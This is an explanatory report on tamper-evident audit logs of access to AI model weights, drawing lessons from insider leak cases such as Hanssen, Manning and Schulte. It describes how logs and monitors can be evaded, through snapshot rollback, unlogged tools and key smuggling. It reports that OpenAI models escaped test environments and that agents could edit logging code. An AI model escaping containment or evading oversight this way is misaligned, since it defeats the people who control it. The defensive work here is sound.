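# Tamper-evident audit logs of access to AI model weights and training infrastructure

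## Why overseers want a record of who touches model weights

A tamper-evident audit log is a record of events that makes any later change or deletion detectable. An AI company can keep one for its model weights, the most valuable files it owns, and for the machines that train and run its models.

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model. During training, the company's computers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Further training, for instance to make the model follow instructions, produces more checkpoints, so a single product can involve many related files. Training infrastructure includes the computers, storage, code, keys and job schedulers (programs that decide which job runs on which machine) that a company uses to train its models and serve them to customers.

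Stealing a model's weights is far cheaper than training the model. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights. The thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. A company cannot recall a leaked model. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, of a permanent leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and pointed to incidents at Meta and Mistral.

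### A normal week

Many people and programs access these files in an ordinary week, and most of them are programs. Researchers load a checkpoint to test it or train it further. Administrators move files between storage systems, make backups and grant permissions. A training job writes new checkpoints as it runs and reads the last one back when a machine fails. Serving machines, the computers that answer customers' requests, load the weights into memory whenever they start. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, run experiments and edit code using credentials lent to them by a person or team. An access event is any recorded read, copy, decryption, change or grant of permission of this kind.

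RAND observed that most uses of a model don't require a copy of its weights. A researcher who wants to know how a model answers, for example, can send it questions through an interface. So the number of people with a good reason to read a full checkpoint may be quite small, even where machines read it all day. RAND also expected theft to be easier to notice because the files are terabytes in size. That helps somewhat, but a serving machine moves just as much data when it starts up as a thief would. A commercial model also has to be online, so the company cannot keep the weights offline and treat every transfer as suspicious.

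Companies usually protect model weights by limiting who can access them and who knows how they are secured. This is sensible, but it makes oversight harder. Directors are responsible for what happens to the weights, and regulators and outside evaluators may have to assess it too. The fewer people have access, the more these overseers depend on the word of the people they are supposed to check. RAND accepted that companies have good reason to keep much of their security planning confidential, but warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences well beyond the company.

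Secrecy also discourages staff who might otherwise speak up. OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that the case raised questions about oversight and independent testing. The allegation may well be correct, but employees who know a lot about the safeguards now have another reason to be careful about whom they tell.

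With an access log, a director can check which accounts read a given checkpoint in October, whether each had permission (and a second person's approval, where the rules require it), and whether any copy went to a machine outside the approved set. These checks require names, times and file identifiers, but not access to the weights. The log is useful only if the director has reason to trust it, since the company's own staff run it on company machines.

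### Three properties of a trustworthy log

A log has integrity if its entries have not been changed or removed. It is complete if it contains every event that should have been recorded. It is consistent if all readers see the same log and each later version extends the earlier one. People tend to group these properties under the word "secure", but a log can have any one of them without the other two.

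Suppose three things happen to one checkpoint on a Monday:

1. At 09:00 Ana, a researcher, reads it.
2. At 11:00 a serving machine loads it.
3. At 14:00 Ben, an administrator, copies it to a portable drive.

Two people will read the log, a director and an outside reviewer.

A log can be intact but still omit events, and a company can show different parts of it to different people. For example, suppose Ben copies model weights with a backup tool that writes no log entries, so the log has two entries instead of three. Nobody changes those two entries afterwards, so the stored log is intact. The company then sends both entries to the director but only the first to the reviewer.

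Suppose the log guarantees only completeness, and all three lines are entered correctly. That night Ben edits the third line to name Ana. The director took a copy of the log at five o'clock and the reviewer will take one on Tuesday, so they will have different accounts of who copied the checkpoint.

The worst of these cases is a log that is only consistent. Ben again copies the weights without leaving an entry, and before anyone has looked at the log, somebody replaces Ana's name in the first line with a colleague's. The director and the reviewer then receive the same two lines, and later versions only add to them, so comparing their copies never reveals either problem.

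Cryptography can help a good deal with a log's integrity and consistency, but much less with its completeness, because no calculation on the entries can reveal an event that was never logged. Completeness depends on where the company places its logging systems and whether someone can reach the weights without going through them.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data in a way that makes it infeasible to find other data with the same value. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any input, from a single word to a file of several terabytes, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who has the data can repeat it, but nobody can rebuild a model from the hash of its weights.

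If the reviewer writes down the hash of Monday's log on Monday evening and Ben edits the third line overnight, the log's hash on Tuesday will not match the reviewer's note. This is the simplest form of tamper evidence, in which Ben can still make the edit but can no longer hide it. The method works only because Ben cannot reach the note. If the company had stored the hash next to the log, Ben could have changed the line, computed a new hash and overwritten the old one.

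A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a particular key. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature on a message (in practice, usually on the message's hash). Anyone can then use the matching public key, which is not secret, to check that the signature fits that exact message and that the holder of the private key made it. A company that signs the hash of its log every evening cannot plausibly disown that log later, unless it can show that someone stole the key.

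A company can put a valid signature on a false statement. It can also sign two different logs, one for the director and one for the reviewer, and both signatures will pass. But if the director and the reviewer compare their logs, they can prove that the company signed contradictory statements, because both carry signatures from the same key.

### Who might tamper

How much protection a log needs depends on whom it has to withstand.

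An outside intruder typically begins with a stolen login, so the first log entries appear under an innocent person's name. The intruder tries to alter the log later, when there are traces to remove. If the log is on the same network as the systems it records, an intruder who gains administrator rights can change or delete any entry that an administrator could.

An ordinary employee who steals data usually can't edit the log and relies on nobody reading it. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer of moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. To catch someone in that position, recording the copying and having someone review the entry matter more than making the entry hard to forge.

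Administrators are harder to guard against because they run the machines that hold the log. They can switch recording off, edit entries or delete them, and they may also have access to the signing key. The simple remedy is to store the log, or at least its hashes, where administrators can't change or delete it.

That remedy fails against the company's own management if the log stays inside the company. Management can give orders to every administrator, and it chooses what the company records and who can read it. It could have an ordinary financial reason to remove entries, such as keeping a lapse from coming to light just before a share sale. To constrain management, someone outside the company must hold a copy of the log, or at least a signed hash of it.

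AI agents may also have credentials. If an agent works under a person's account, a log that records only account names will not separate the person's acts from the agent's. An agent with permission to edit code may also be able to edit the logging code. This is plausible, since OpenAI's models have already escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations (The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026).

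RAND approached the question of adversaries from the side of theft. It set out five security levels, each named by the strongest kind of attack that a company at that level could probably stop:

- Security Level 1: amateur attempts.
- Security Level 2: opportunistic efforts by professionals.
- Security Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Security Level 4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services.
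- Security Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

RAND's levels rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply, so they are best read as informed judgement. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It set aside the danger that someone might alter a model, though an access log should record alterations too. And because RAND wrote for companies defending themselves, the levels don't cover a management that wants to conceal its own conduct.

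### The recorder in the conference room

In the autumn of 2026, two stories about OpenAI brought these questions from the security literature into the news.

On September 30, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On October 9, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The room had no camera when the recorder was installed. Footage from elsewhere in the offices placed the engineer near the room, which he had no authority to enter, half a dozen times in September, and a camera that OpenAI then added filmed him checking behind the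 television. In audit-log terms, the original footage may have had perfect integrity, but it was incomplete because it did not show who installed the recorder.

Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The espionage theory has since looked weaker. When granting bail of $1 million on November 24, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due to start in January 2027. The defence says prosecutors have conceded that they found no new evidence of trade-secret theft, while prosecutors say the defence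 has no basis for treating the investigation as finished. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese-language account based on CNBC's reporting, includes both positions.

A log of access to weights would not have caught the recorder, but it would help outsiders judge OpenAI's statement after the arrest that it had "no indications" of the engineer improperly accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code or customer data. That may be true, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI checked a complete record of the engineer's access and found nothing, or had no such record to check. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported that some researchers drew a different lesson, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Those researchers are probably right, though tighter controls also reduce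 the number of people who could confirm a statement like OpenAI's from their own knowledge.

The second story, published by Reuters in November, appeared in AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including to top leaders and the board. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They complained that access was too broad. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it.

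OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One source told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, and on November 2 OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026).

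If the weights are stored outside the shared code repository, being able to read the code does not mean being able to read the model, which is a fair answer to part of the complaint. It leaves open who can reach the weights, and whether any code in the repository runs on machines with permission to read them. A person who can change such code may not need permission of their own. When staff warn directors about access and management reassures them, the directors can settle these questions only with a record that neither side was able to rewrite.

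## What audit trails revealed in government leaks

Most public evidence on how well access records work against insiders comes from governments, because their leaks tend to end in trials and official inquiries. The leakers took documents rather than model weights, but like an AI company's staff, they had valid accounts and jobs that explained their presence on the system. After each leak, investigators had to work out who had opened which files and what they had taken. The director of an AI company would want the same answers about weights.

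### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. In his last two years of spying, he took most of his material from the Automated Case Support system (ACS), which had held the Bureau's case files since 1995. As a headquarters supervisor he had wide reading rights, and he kept them during a six-year posting to the State Department. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), nobody checked his work or attendance during that posting.

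ACS logged what its users searched for and opened. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the report of a commission led by former FBI director William Webster, describes Hanssen's logged activity. He searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the names of agents on espionage squads and the code names of espionage investigations. He looked through administrative files to see whether the FBI was watching the places where he left packages for his handlers. He also searched more than twenty times for members of the Clinton family, who had nothing to do with his work.

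No one asked Hanssen about these searches. Justice Department rules required ACS to have an audit function, but the FBI looked at the audit trail only after an allegation. The system's one alarm sent a "silent hit" to the agent in charge when employees without permission searched for certain restricted cases. It could not go off for files Hanssen was authorized to open, and many sensitive files were left open because agents had never learned how to restrict them.

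Meanwhile the FBI was hunting for a spy and had settled on a CIA officer, whom it later cleared. Hanssen followed that investigation in ACS. He worked out who the suspect was, learned that the FBI had removed its surveillance devices from the suspect's home, and noticed that nobody was adding documents to the file. He concluded that the case was closed and that the investigators might turn to him next. They did in late 2000, when the FBI received information that identified him.

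FBI staff then read the logs and found thousands of files that Hanssen had downloaded, or had displayed for long enough to read or print, including about 500 that should have carried tighter restrictions. They could not establish how many of these he had passed on. An access log entry shows that someone had the opportunity to take a file, but Hanssen made his deliveries on disk and paper, which the system did not record.

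Both inquiries concluded that a routine audit would have drawn attention to Hanssen. The investigators already knew whose entries to read, while an auditor in 1999 would have had to review searches from the whole Bureau. Still, a simple automatic rule could have flagged an employee who repeatedly searched for his own address, and Hanssen would have struggled to explain why he was also searching for his drop sites. He told debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought detection very likely. This is a convicted spy's account of himself, but it fits his repeated checks on whether anyone was watching him.

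Hanssen was good at explaining away his breaches of computer security. In 1992 he took a classified document from a colleague's hard drive, then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security. Later, FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on his computer at the State Department. They wrote up the incident and referred it to the official responsible for security programmes. Hanssen said he had needed the program to connect a colour printer. Nobody pursued the matter further or recorded it in his personnel or security file.

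Hanssen's earlier spying often left no record. In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviet authorities had arrested Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, its two most important sources in the KGB. A task force of six tried to find out which FBI employees had had access to their cases. Poor document controls made this impossible, so the task force investigated nobody. In September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although Hanssen had given both names to the KGB two years before. OpenAI's "no indications" statement raises the same doubt, because a lack of evidence may only reflect a lack of records.

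Some agents had distrusted ACS from the start and kept their most sensitive files out of it. The New York office generally refused to upload certain national-security material, and the Commission found that Hanssen's spying endangered only two human sources run from New York, while Washington suffered badly. New York was right about the risk, but its caution also meant that the Bureau's main system had no record of who read those files. Espionage units elsewhere built private databases that the security staff did not supervise. Researchers who find a company's official weight store slow or insecure may also be tempted to keep weights outside it.

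In 2003, two years after the arrest, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI still relied on case agents to review access to their own cases after the fact, with no third party involved. The FBI replied that improving ACS would not be "a smart business decision" because it planned to replace the system.

### Chelsea Manning

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, arrived in Iraq in October 2009. Over the following months she gave WikiLeaks military reports from two wars, assessments of Guantánamo detainees and many State Department cables. She carried the files out on rewritable discs, some labelled as music. In May 2010 she told Adrian Lamo, a hacker, about this in an online chat, and he told the authorities. *United States v. Manning*, the Army appeals court's 2018 opinion, describes the case.

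The logs became evidence at her trial, so the people who kept them had to explain how they worked. For many witnesses, the two sides agreed on a written statement of what the witness would say. Six of these statements, all titled *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), describe the records available to investigators.

The military reports came from a database called CIDNE. Patrick Hoeffel, an engineer who helped build it, said that at the time it recorded who wrote reports but not who read them, and that anyone on the classified network could browse as a guest. With no access log to consult, he dated the copying from the leaked files. Soldiers updated the reports constantly, and the leaked Afghan data included an update saved at 11:51:30 on 7 January 2010 but not one saved at 11:52:27, so Manning must have taken the last of it in the 57 seconds between. The same method gave a window of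 14 minutes and 51 seconds on 3 January for the Iraq data.

This method established a time but didn't identify a person, and it depended on WikiLeaks publishing the files. It would be of little use for stolen model weights, because a thief can keep them private and a saved checkpoint doesn't change from minute to minute.

The State Department kept a log of requests for the cables. According to Albert Janek, who managed it, each line gave the requesting computer's network address, the time, the item requested and whether the request had succeeded. Staff looked at the log about once a quarter, typically to count the organisations using the service. When Kirk Ellis, an Army investigator, collected it in June 2010, he could copy only the entries for January to June 2009 and from 30 April 2010 onwards. The ten months in between were missing because of what Ellis called an "electronic recording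 gap".

That gap covered more than six months of Manning's time in Iraq. In late March 2010 she put Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk, on her work computer, and forensic evidence pointed to about 250,000 downloaded cables. The server log for May contained requests from one of her two workstations, but for the preceding months investigators had to rely on systems that recorded much less.

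According to Gerald Mundy, who supervised the search of the State Department's firewall records, the log showed when each workstation connected to the cable server, for instance on 14 February 2010, but not what Manning read there. CENTAUR, a Defense Department system, measured traffic between computers. It recorded, for example, a transfer of 1,305,267 bytes to one of the workstations on 19 December 2009 that took just under two minutes, according to James Downey, who managed the programme. CENTAUR collected data at relatively few points and missed traffic that stayed inside the military's network in Iraq. It did not alert analysts to suspicious activity on its own, though they could write scripts to search for it, and other tools on the network raised alarms for known threats.

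CENTAUR had gaps too. O'Brien (2013) covered the testimony of David Shaver, the Army's main forensic examiner, in *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013* and in later reporting. O'Brien reported from that testimony that the CENTAUR records for Manning's machines were missing for 74 of the 192 days in question. *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables*, a trial report by Manning's supporters, says that the gaps probably came from failures in CENTAUR. Downey said that a sharp break in a computer's history means either that a sensor has failed or that someone has turned the computer off, so a gap in the log doesn't prove that the computer was unused.

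It was also easier to identify a computer from the logs than a person. Stephen Buchanan, who handled security for Intelink, the search engine of the classified networks, said it tracked users by network address, not login. Its logs contained the exact search terms from Manning's workstations, but O'Brien noted that Manning shared a computer with another soldier. Prosecutors needed other evidence, such as her chats, to show that she had made the searches. Shaver could show that someone had successfully opened an Army report about WikiLeaks once, on 1 December 2009, but could not tell from the log whether Manning had looked at it.

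The supporters' report describes a day with 149,000 transmissions between Manning's computer and the State Department's database, which Shaver thought were probably automated. The defence established that the number could include failed attempts, so it is not a count of cables taken.

Witnesses gave surprisingly weak reasons for trusting the logs. Janek said that the cable log was accurate because only three people, including Janek, had access to it. Buchanan mentioned a secure server, a small number of authorised staff and a weekly review, but the review only checked that the system was still writing entries. Mundy ruled out any error in the firewall log because it overwrote its oldest entries when it ran out of space, which keeps a log running but can also lose evidence.

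Ellis used hashes to check that the copied logs matched the originals. This was good practice and protected the evidence from the day of collection, but it could not show that the files were complete or unaltered before then. This mattered little in Manning's case, because she pleaded guilty to passing on more than 75 cables and her lawyers accepted the statements. An outside reviewer who had only the assurances of three administrators would have good reason to want more evidence.

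The military judge sentenced Manning to 35 years, and President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017. The Defense Department's main response was to make copying harder. According to DVIDS, the military's media service, the department's chief information officer, Teresa Takai, told a Senate committee that its ability to monitor what people did on classified computers had been limited. She said the department had now disabled copying to removable media on nearly 90 percent of those computers.

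### Edward Snowden

The American government and Edward Snowden did not agree on how much he took, even after years of investigation. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists a large set of its documents in 2013. In 2014 he told *Wired* that official estimates were far too high. He said he had tried to leave traces that would let investigators separate the documents he copied from those he had merely "touched". The same year James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told *The Washington Post* that Snowden seemed to have taken less than officials first thought, because he could not download much of what he had looked at. But in 2016 the House Intelligence Committee put the number of documents he removed at 1.5 million.

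The two sides were partly counting different things. If an agency has a record of which files a person opened but no reliable record of which ones they copied, the number opened is the highest count it can defend, and a cautious damage assessment will treat every opened file as lost. Hanssen's investigators had the same problem with far fewer files.

Snowden had also worked as a systems administrator. Administrators have ordinary reasons to move large amounts of data, so heavy traffic from such an account is not suspicious in itself. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed its latest leak-detection software at the Hawaii site before he left.

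The agency then began a programme called Secure the Net. In 2016, three years after the Snowden leaks, the Defense Department's inspector general audited seven of the programme's measures and found that three fell short. The NSA had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users, and it had not effectively cut the number of those users or of the people allowed to transfer data between systems. It also lacked a reliable count of privileged users from before the programme, which made any claimed reduction hard to check.

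### Joshua Schulte

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and had administrator rights on the network where his group developed them. In April 2016 he copied the group's files, and in March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish them. In October 2017 a CIA task force reported that staff shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable media, no monitoring of user activity, and no robust audit capability for its servers.

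The task force estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data had been stolen. The upper figure is almost 190 times the lower one because the records were too limited to narrow the range. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, nearly a year after it happened. The task force wrote that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state that did not publish them, the agency might still not know of it.

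Schulte is the clearest example of a suspect who could destroy the evidence. The group's documents sat on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. An administrator can save such a machine's entire state as a snapshot and restore it later. According to prosecutors, Schulte had lost some of his privileges a few days before the theft. On 20 April 2016 he saved a snapshot, then restored one from before the change, which gave him back his access. He copied the backups, returned the machine to the snapshot he had just made, and deleted log files.

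An attacker can erase entries from an ordinary log without editing it by restoring a virtual machine to an earlier snapshot. Any log stored on the machine returns to its earlier state too, and loses every entry made since the snapshot. AI companies also use virtual machines, so an access log stored on the machine it describes would have the same weakness.

Enough traces survived for investigators to reconstruct much of what happened. In the *Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020), a prosecution witness explains a log of the commands typed in an administrator session. The witness tied the session to Schulte through his workstation's network address and the fingerprint of his private key, a unique identifier that matched the public key on the server. A shared password can't link a session to one person, because everyone who uses it looks the same in the log.

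The gaps still mattered in court, where the defence argued that the network was so insecure that other people could have taken the files. The CIA's own findings lent some support to this argument. In March 2020 the jury failed to agree on the main charges, though it convicted Schulte of contempt and of lying to the FBI. A second jury convicted him of the theft in July 2022. In 2024 he was sentenced to 40 years, which also covered a conviction for child abuse images.

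### Jack Teixeira and Nathan Laatsch

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified information with people he knew on Discord, a chat platform, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed pages. By his arrest in April 2023, the government could search its records quickly. An FBI affidavit cited one agency's logs, which showed that he opened a document roughly a day before its contents appeared online. Another agency's records showed that on 6 April, the day the press first reported the leak, he searched classified reporting for the word "leak".

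More than twenty years after Hanssen typed his own name into ACS, the authorities had a very similar clue within days, but the documents had already spread across the internet.

His colleagues had seen signs much earlier. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that they caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and that he kept looking at material unrelated to his job after supervisors told him to stop. Some of this was recorded in memos. People in his chain of command knew of as many as four incidents, and a few who knew the most deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought a proper report would probably have ended the leak several months sooner. The unit also had no controls to monitor printing, so the night shift could print a great deal without anyone noticing.

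The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024, and that November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years. The warnings in this case came from people rather than log entries, but a log alert also works only if the recipient is willing to pass on bad news about a colleague.

Nathan Laatsch worked in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, so he would have understood this sort of monitoring better than most. In May 2025 prosecutors charged him with trying to pass classified information to a friendly foreign government. They alleged that over about three days he copied information from his screen onto a notepad and carried the pages out of the building. According to prosecutors, the investigation began with a tip that someone had offered the information, and the supposed foreign official he dealt with was an FBI agent.

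If the charge is right, an access log could have shown at most that an authorised employee had read some documents, because it would not have recorded handwritten notes. Weights are easier to protect than secrets in this respect, since nobody can copy several terabytes by hand.

### Where the records failed

Routine review of access logs did not uncover the leak in any of these cases. The cases are good evidence of how audit records fail but poor evidence of how often, because the public record includes only leaks that came to light, mostly large ones that ended in court. When a review stops an employee early, the agency may withdraw the person's access without disclosing it, and a theft that nobody notices never becomes a case.

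| Failure | Where it happened | Would a tamper-evident log have addressed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | FBI paper files in the 1980s; readers of the CIDNE reports; printing in Teixeira's unit | No. It protects only the entries that a system makes. |
| Recorded under a shared account | Shared administrator passwords at the CIA; similarly, Manning's shared computer | No. It would faithfully preserve an ambiguous entry. |
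| Deletable by the suspect | Schulte's deleted logs and restored snapshot | Yes, if the entries or their hashes had already left the machine. |
| Recorded and unread | Hanssen's searches; the State Department's cable log | No. Someone still has to look. |
| Read and not acted on | Hanssen's password-breaking program; the memos about Teixeira | No, though an outside reader might have been less reluctant to act. |

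Only Schulte's case involves the deletion of log entries, which tamper-evident logs are meant to expose. A hash of the log stored elsewhere would have revealed the deletion, but to recover the entries, the CIA would have needed a full copy of the log that he could not reach.

The ten months missing from the State Department's log don't fit neatly into any row. A recording failure and a deliberate deletion would have left the same gap, and the people best placed to tell which had happened were the three with access to the log. If each entry had depended on the ones before it, and someone outside that group had regularly saved hashes of the log, investigators could at least have learned whether the missing entries had ever existed.

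## Choosing what to record and where to record it

Anyone setting up an access log for model weights has to decide which events to record, and then find places in the system where nobody can carry out those events without being recorded. The CIDNE database logged who wrote reports but not who read them, so however carefully the log was handled afterwards, it could not show who had read a report.

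### Events worth an entry

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single record that follows a model from the collection of its training data to its use by customers. If a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable loan, the bank needs to know which version of the model answered, which settings it used and who approved the release. In many companies, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and waivers in the same record as the technical events, along with the reasons for each decision and its limits.

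That idea carries over well to weights. A director who reads that Ben copied a checkpoint learns little until the record also shows who allowed it and on what terms. But their list mostly concerns how organisations train, test and release a model, so an access log needs more:

- reads, copies and loads of a checkpoint, including backups and restores
- the creation, alteration and deletion of checkpoints, including further training and conversion to a smaller numerical format
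- every release of a decryption key, and the creation, replacement or deletion of keys
- grants and removals of permission, changes to group membership, approvals, waivers and emergency access
- new versions of any code that can read the weights, and hands-on sessions on machines that hold them
- transfers out of the approved set of machines, by network or on a drive
- changes to the logging itself, such as stopping it, exempting a user, resetting the clock or restoring an earlier snapshot

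The log should also include refused requests, marked as refused. Without that label, failed attempts can inflate a count of successful requests, as they may have done at Manning's trial.

Permission changes matter because they make later reads look normal. Joshua Schulte regained his lost access by restoring a snapshot, and a log of file reads alone would have shown an administrator opening files with valid rights. Changes to group membership can hide even more, because the record of adding a user to a group that can read forty checkpoints might not list any of them.

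Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview works extensively as an autonomous agent but has no permission to manage access controls, according to the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Reviewers can check that rule by searching the log for permission changes made under an agent's identity. But an agent could also affect permissions through the code it writes. Claude models write a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and some of that code may well determine who can read what. Reviewers concerned about this would also have to look at code changes and who approved them.

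Every one of these events needs an entry. Monitoring systems often check only a sample of activity. For example, Anthropic uses AI models to read through the activity of its internal agents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own document, one monitor reads 25% of the more consequential tool calls by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. Sampling makes sense there because reading text costs money, but logging access to a file costs almost nothing, and a thief needs only one full copy. If a storage system splits a single load into thousands of small requests, it can combine them into one entry per job and file, provided it keeps the totals.

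### What a good entry contains

In the earlier example, Ben copied a checkpoint to a portable drive at 14:00 on Monday. A good entry for that copy might look like this:

| Field | Ben's copy | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Ben's own account, on a workstation assigned to Ben; no AI agent | Narrows the act to one person |
| Authority | Storage administrator role; Carla approved the copy at 13:40 | Shows which rule allowed it, and who agreed |
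| Object | One checkpoint, under an identifier that nobody can reassign | Shows which model was at stake |
| Operation and result | Copy, completed | Separates a success from an attempt |
| Bytes moved | 1 terabyte | Separates a full copy from a glance at the file's first lines |
| Destination | Portable drive, with its serial number | Shows where to look for the copy |
| Time | 14:00 to 14:33 | Allows comparison with other records |
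| Job | None; Ben typed the command in a named session | Separates routine work from a manual act |

If an AI agent had made the copy with Ben's credentials, the entry should name both the agent and Ben. The authority field is easy to neglect, because a system can record that it allowed a request without recording why. If the rules later change, nobody can tell from the log whether the access was proper at the time.

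Some of these values are more trustworthy than others. The storage system can count the bytes itself, but Ben supplies any explanation of what the copy was for. A company should fill in as many fields as it can from its own measurements and mark any that come from the person making the request.

### Recording the release of keys

A program that reports its own activity gives weak protection, because a person can use a different program, as happened with Ben's backup tool in the earlier example. It is safer to record access to something every reader needs, which for an encrypted file is the key.

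The company encrypts each checkpoint with a separate data key, then encrypts that key with a master key kept inside a key service, often in tamper-resistant hardware. To read the weights, a program fetches the encrypted file and sends the key service a request to decrypt the data key. The service checks the requester's identity and whether the rules allow the request, writes a log entry, and only then returns the data key.

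If the service released the key before writing the log entry, a well-timed crash could lose the entry. For the same reason, the service should refuse to release keys when it cannot reach the log. A logging fault could then stop customer-facing machines from starting, so engineers will want an override. They should probably have one, but each use must trigger an entry in a separate log and a prompt call to someone outside the team.

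With keys under this control, a stolen disk or backup is unreadable by itself, so the risk is that someone also steals the key. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs to smuggle out only a small key. A typical key is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, which is short enough to copy by hand onto a notepad like the one prosecutors say Nathan Laatsch used.

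The log of key releases shows who could read the weights. It cannot show what they did next, because the program decrypts the file itself and no longer needs the key service. The log entry is the same whether the program loads the weights to answer customers, writes an unencrypted copy to another disk, or keeps the key and uses it a month later on a second copy of the file. Hanssen's investigators had a similar difficulty with the files he had displayed on screen.

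Using a separate key for each checkpoint limits how much one key release exposes. Replacing keys regularly also helps, though it doesn't protect copies already made under the old key. Releasing keys only to machines running known software helps more, because no person ever handles a key.

### Checking the software that receives the key

To do this, the company first has its build system sign every approved program, and it sets its machines to reject unsigned ones. An administrator with full control of a machine could switch that check off, so the key service needs evidence that the administrator can't forge. Hardware attestation, which some processors and AI accelerators (the chips that run models) support, can provide it:

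1. The manufacturer puts a private key into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads.
3. The key service sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with its list of approved software.
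5. If everything matches, it sends the data key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.

The log can then record which program received the key as well as which account requested it. If the approved program has no function for saving weights, and the hardware keeps other software out of its memory, a reviewer can rule out much of what might have happened after the key was released.

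Attackers may still get around attestation. The hashes describe the software at the moment of measurement, so they may not change if an intruder later exploits a bug in an approved program. Someone with physical access and enough skill might attack the chip itself. The easiest route is probably the list of approved software, because anyone who can add to the list can approve a program that copies weights. Each addition should therefore have its own log entry and a second approver.

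Attestation also suits serving better than research. Serving machines run the same program for days, while researchers change their code many times in an afternoon and would tire of waiting for approvals. Companies cannot add attestation everywhere at short notice. Some of the facilities and hardware for RAND's Security Level 5 need years of planning, so a company should choose its recording points before it orders the machines.

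### Storage, jobs, network exits and drives

Storage systems can record each read with the account, file, number of bytes and requesting machine. These records can show repeated reads that the key service doesn't see, such as when a program receives a key once but reads the file five times. But they don't cover reads from other places, such as the local disk of a serving machine or a snapshot of the whole drive, or what the requesting program does with the data. Companies usually split large models into many files, and a thief might read only one a day, so reviewers need totals over weeks.

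The job scheduler can show what an access was for, because it can record who launched a job, which version of the code the job runs, which machines it occupies and which checkpoint it may open. It can record much less of what happens inside a running job, particularly if a person or an agent can connect to the job and type new commands.

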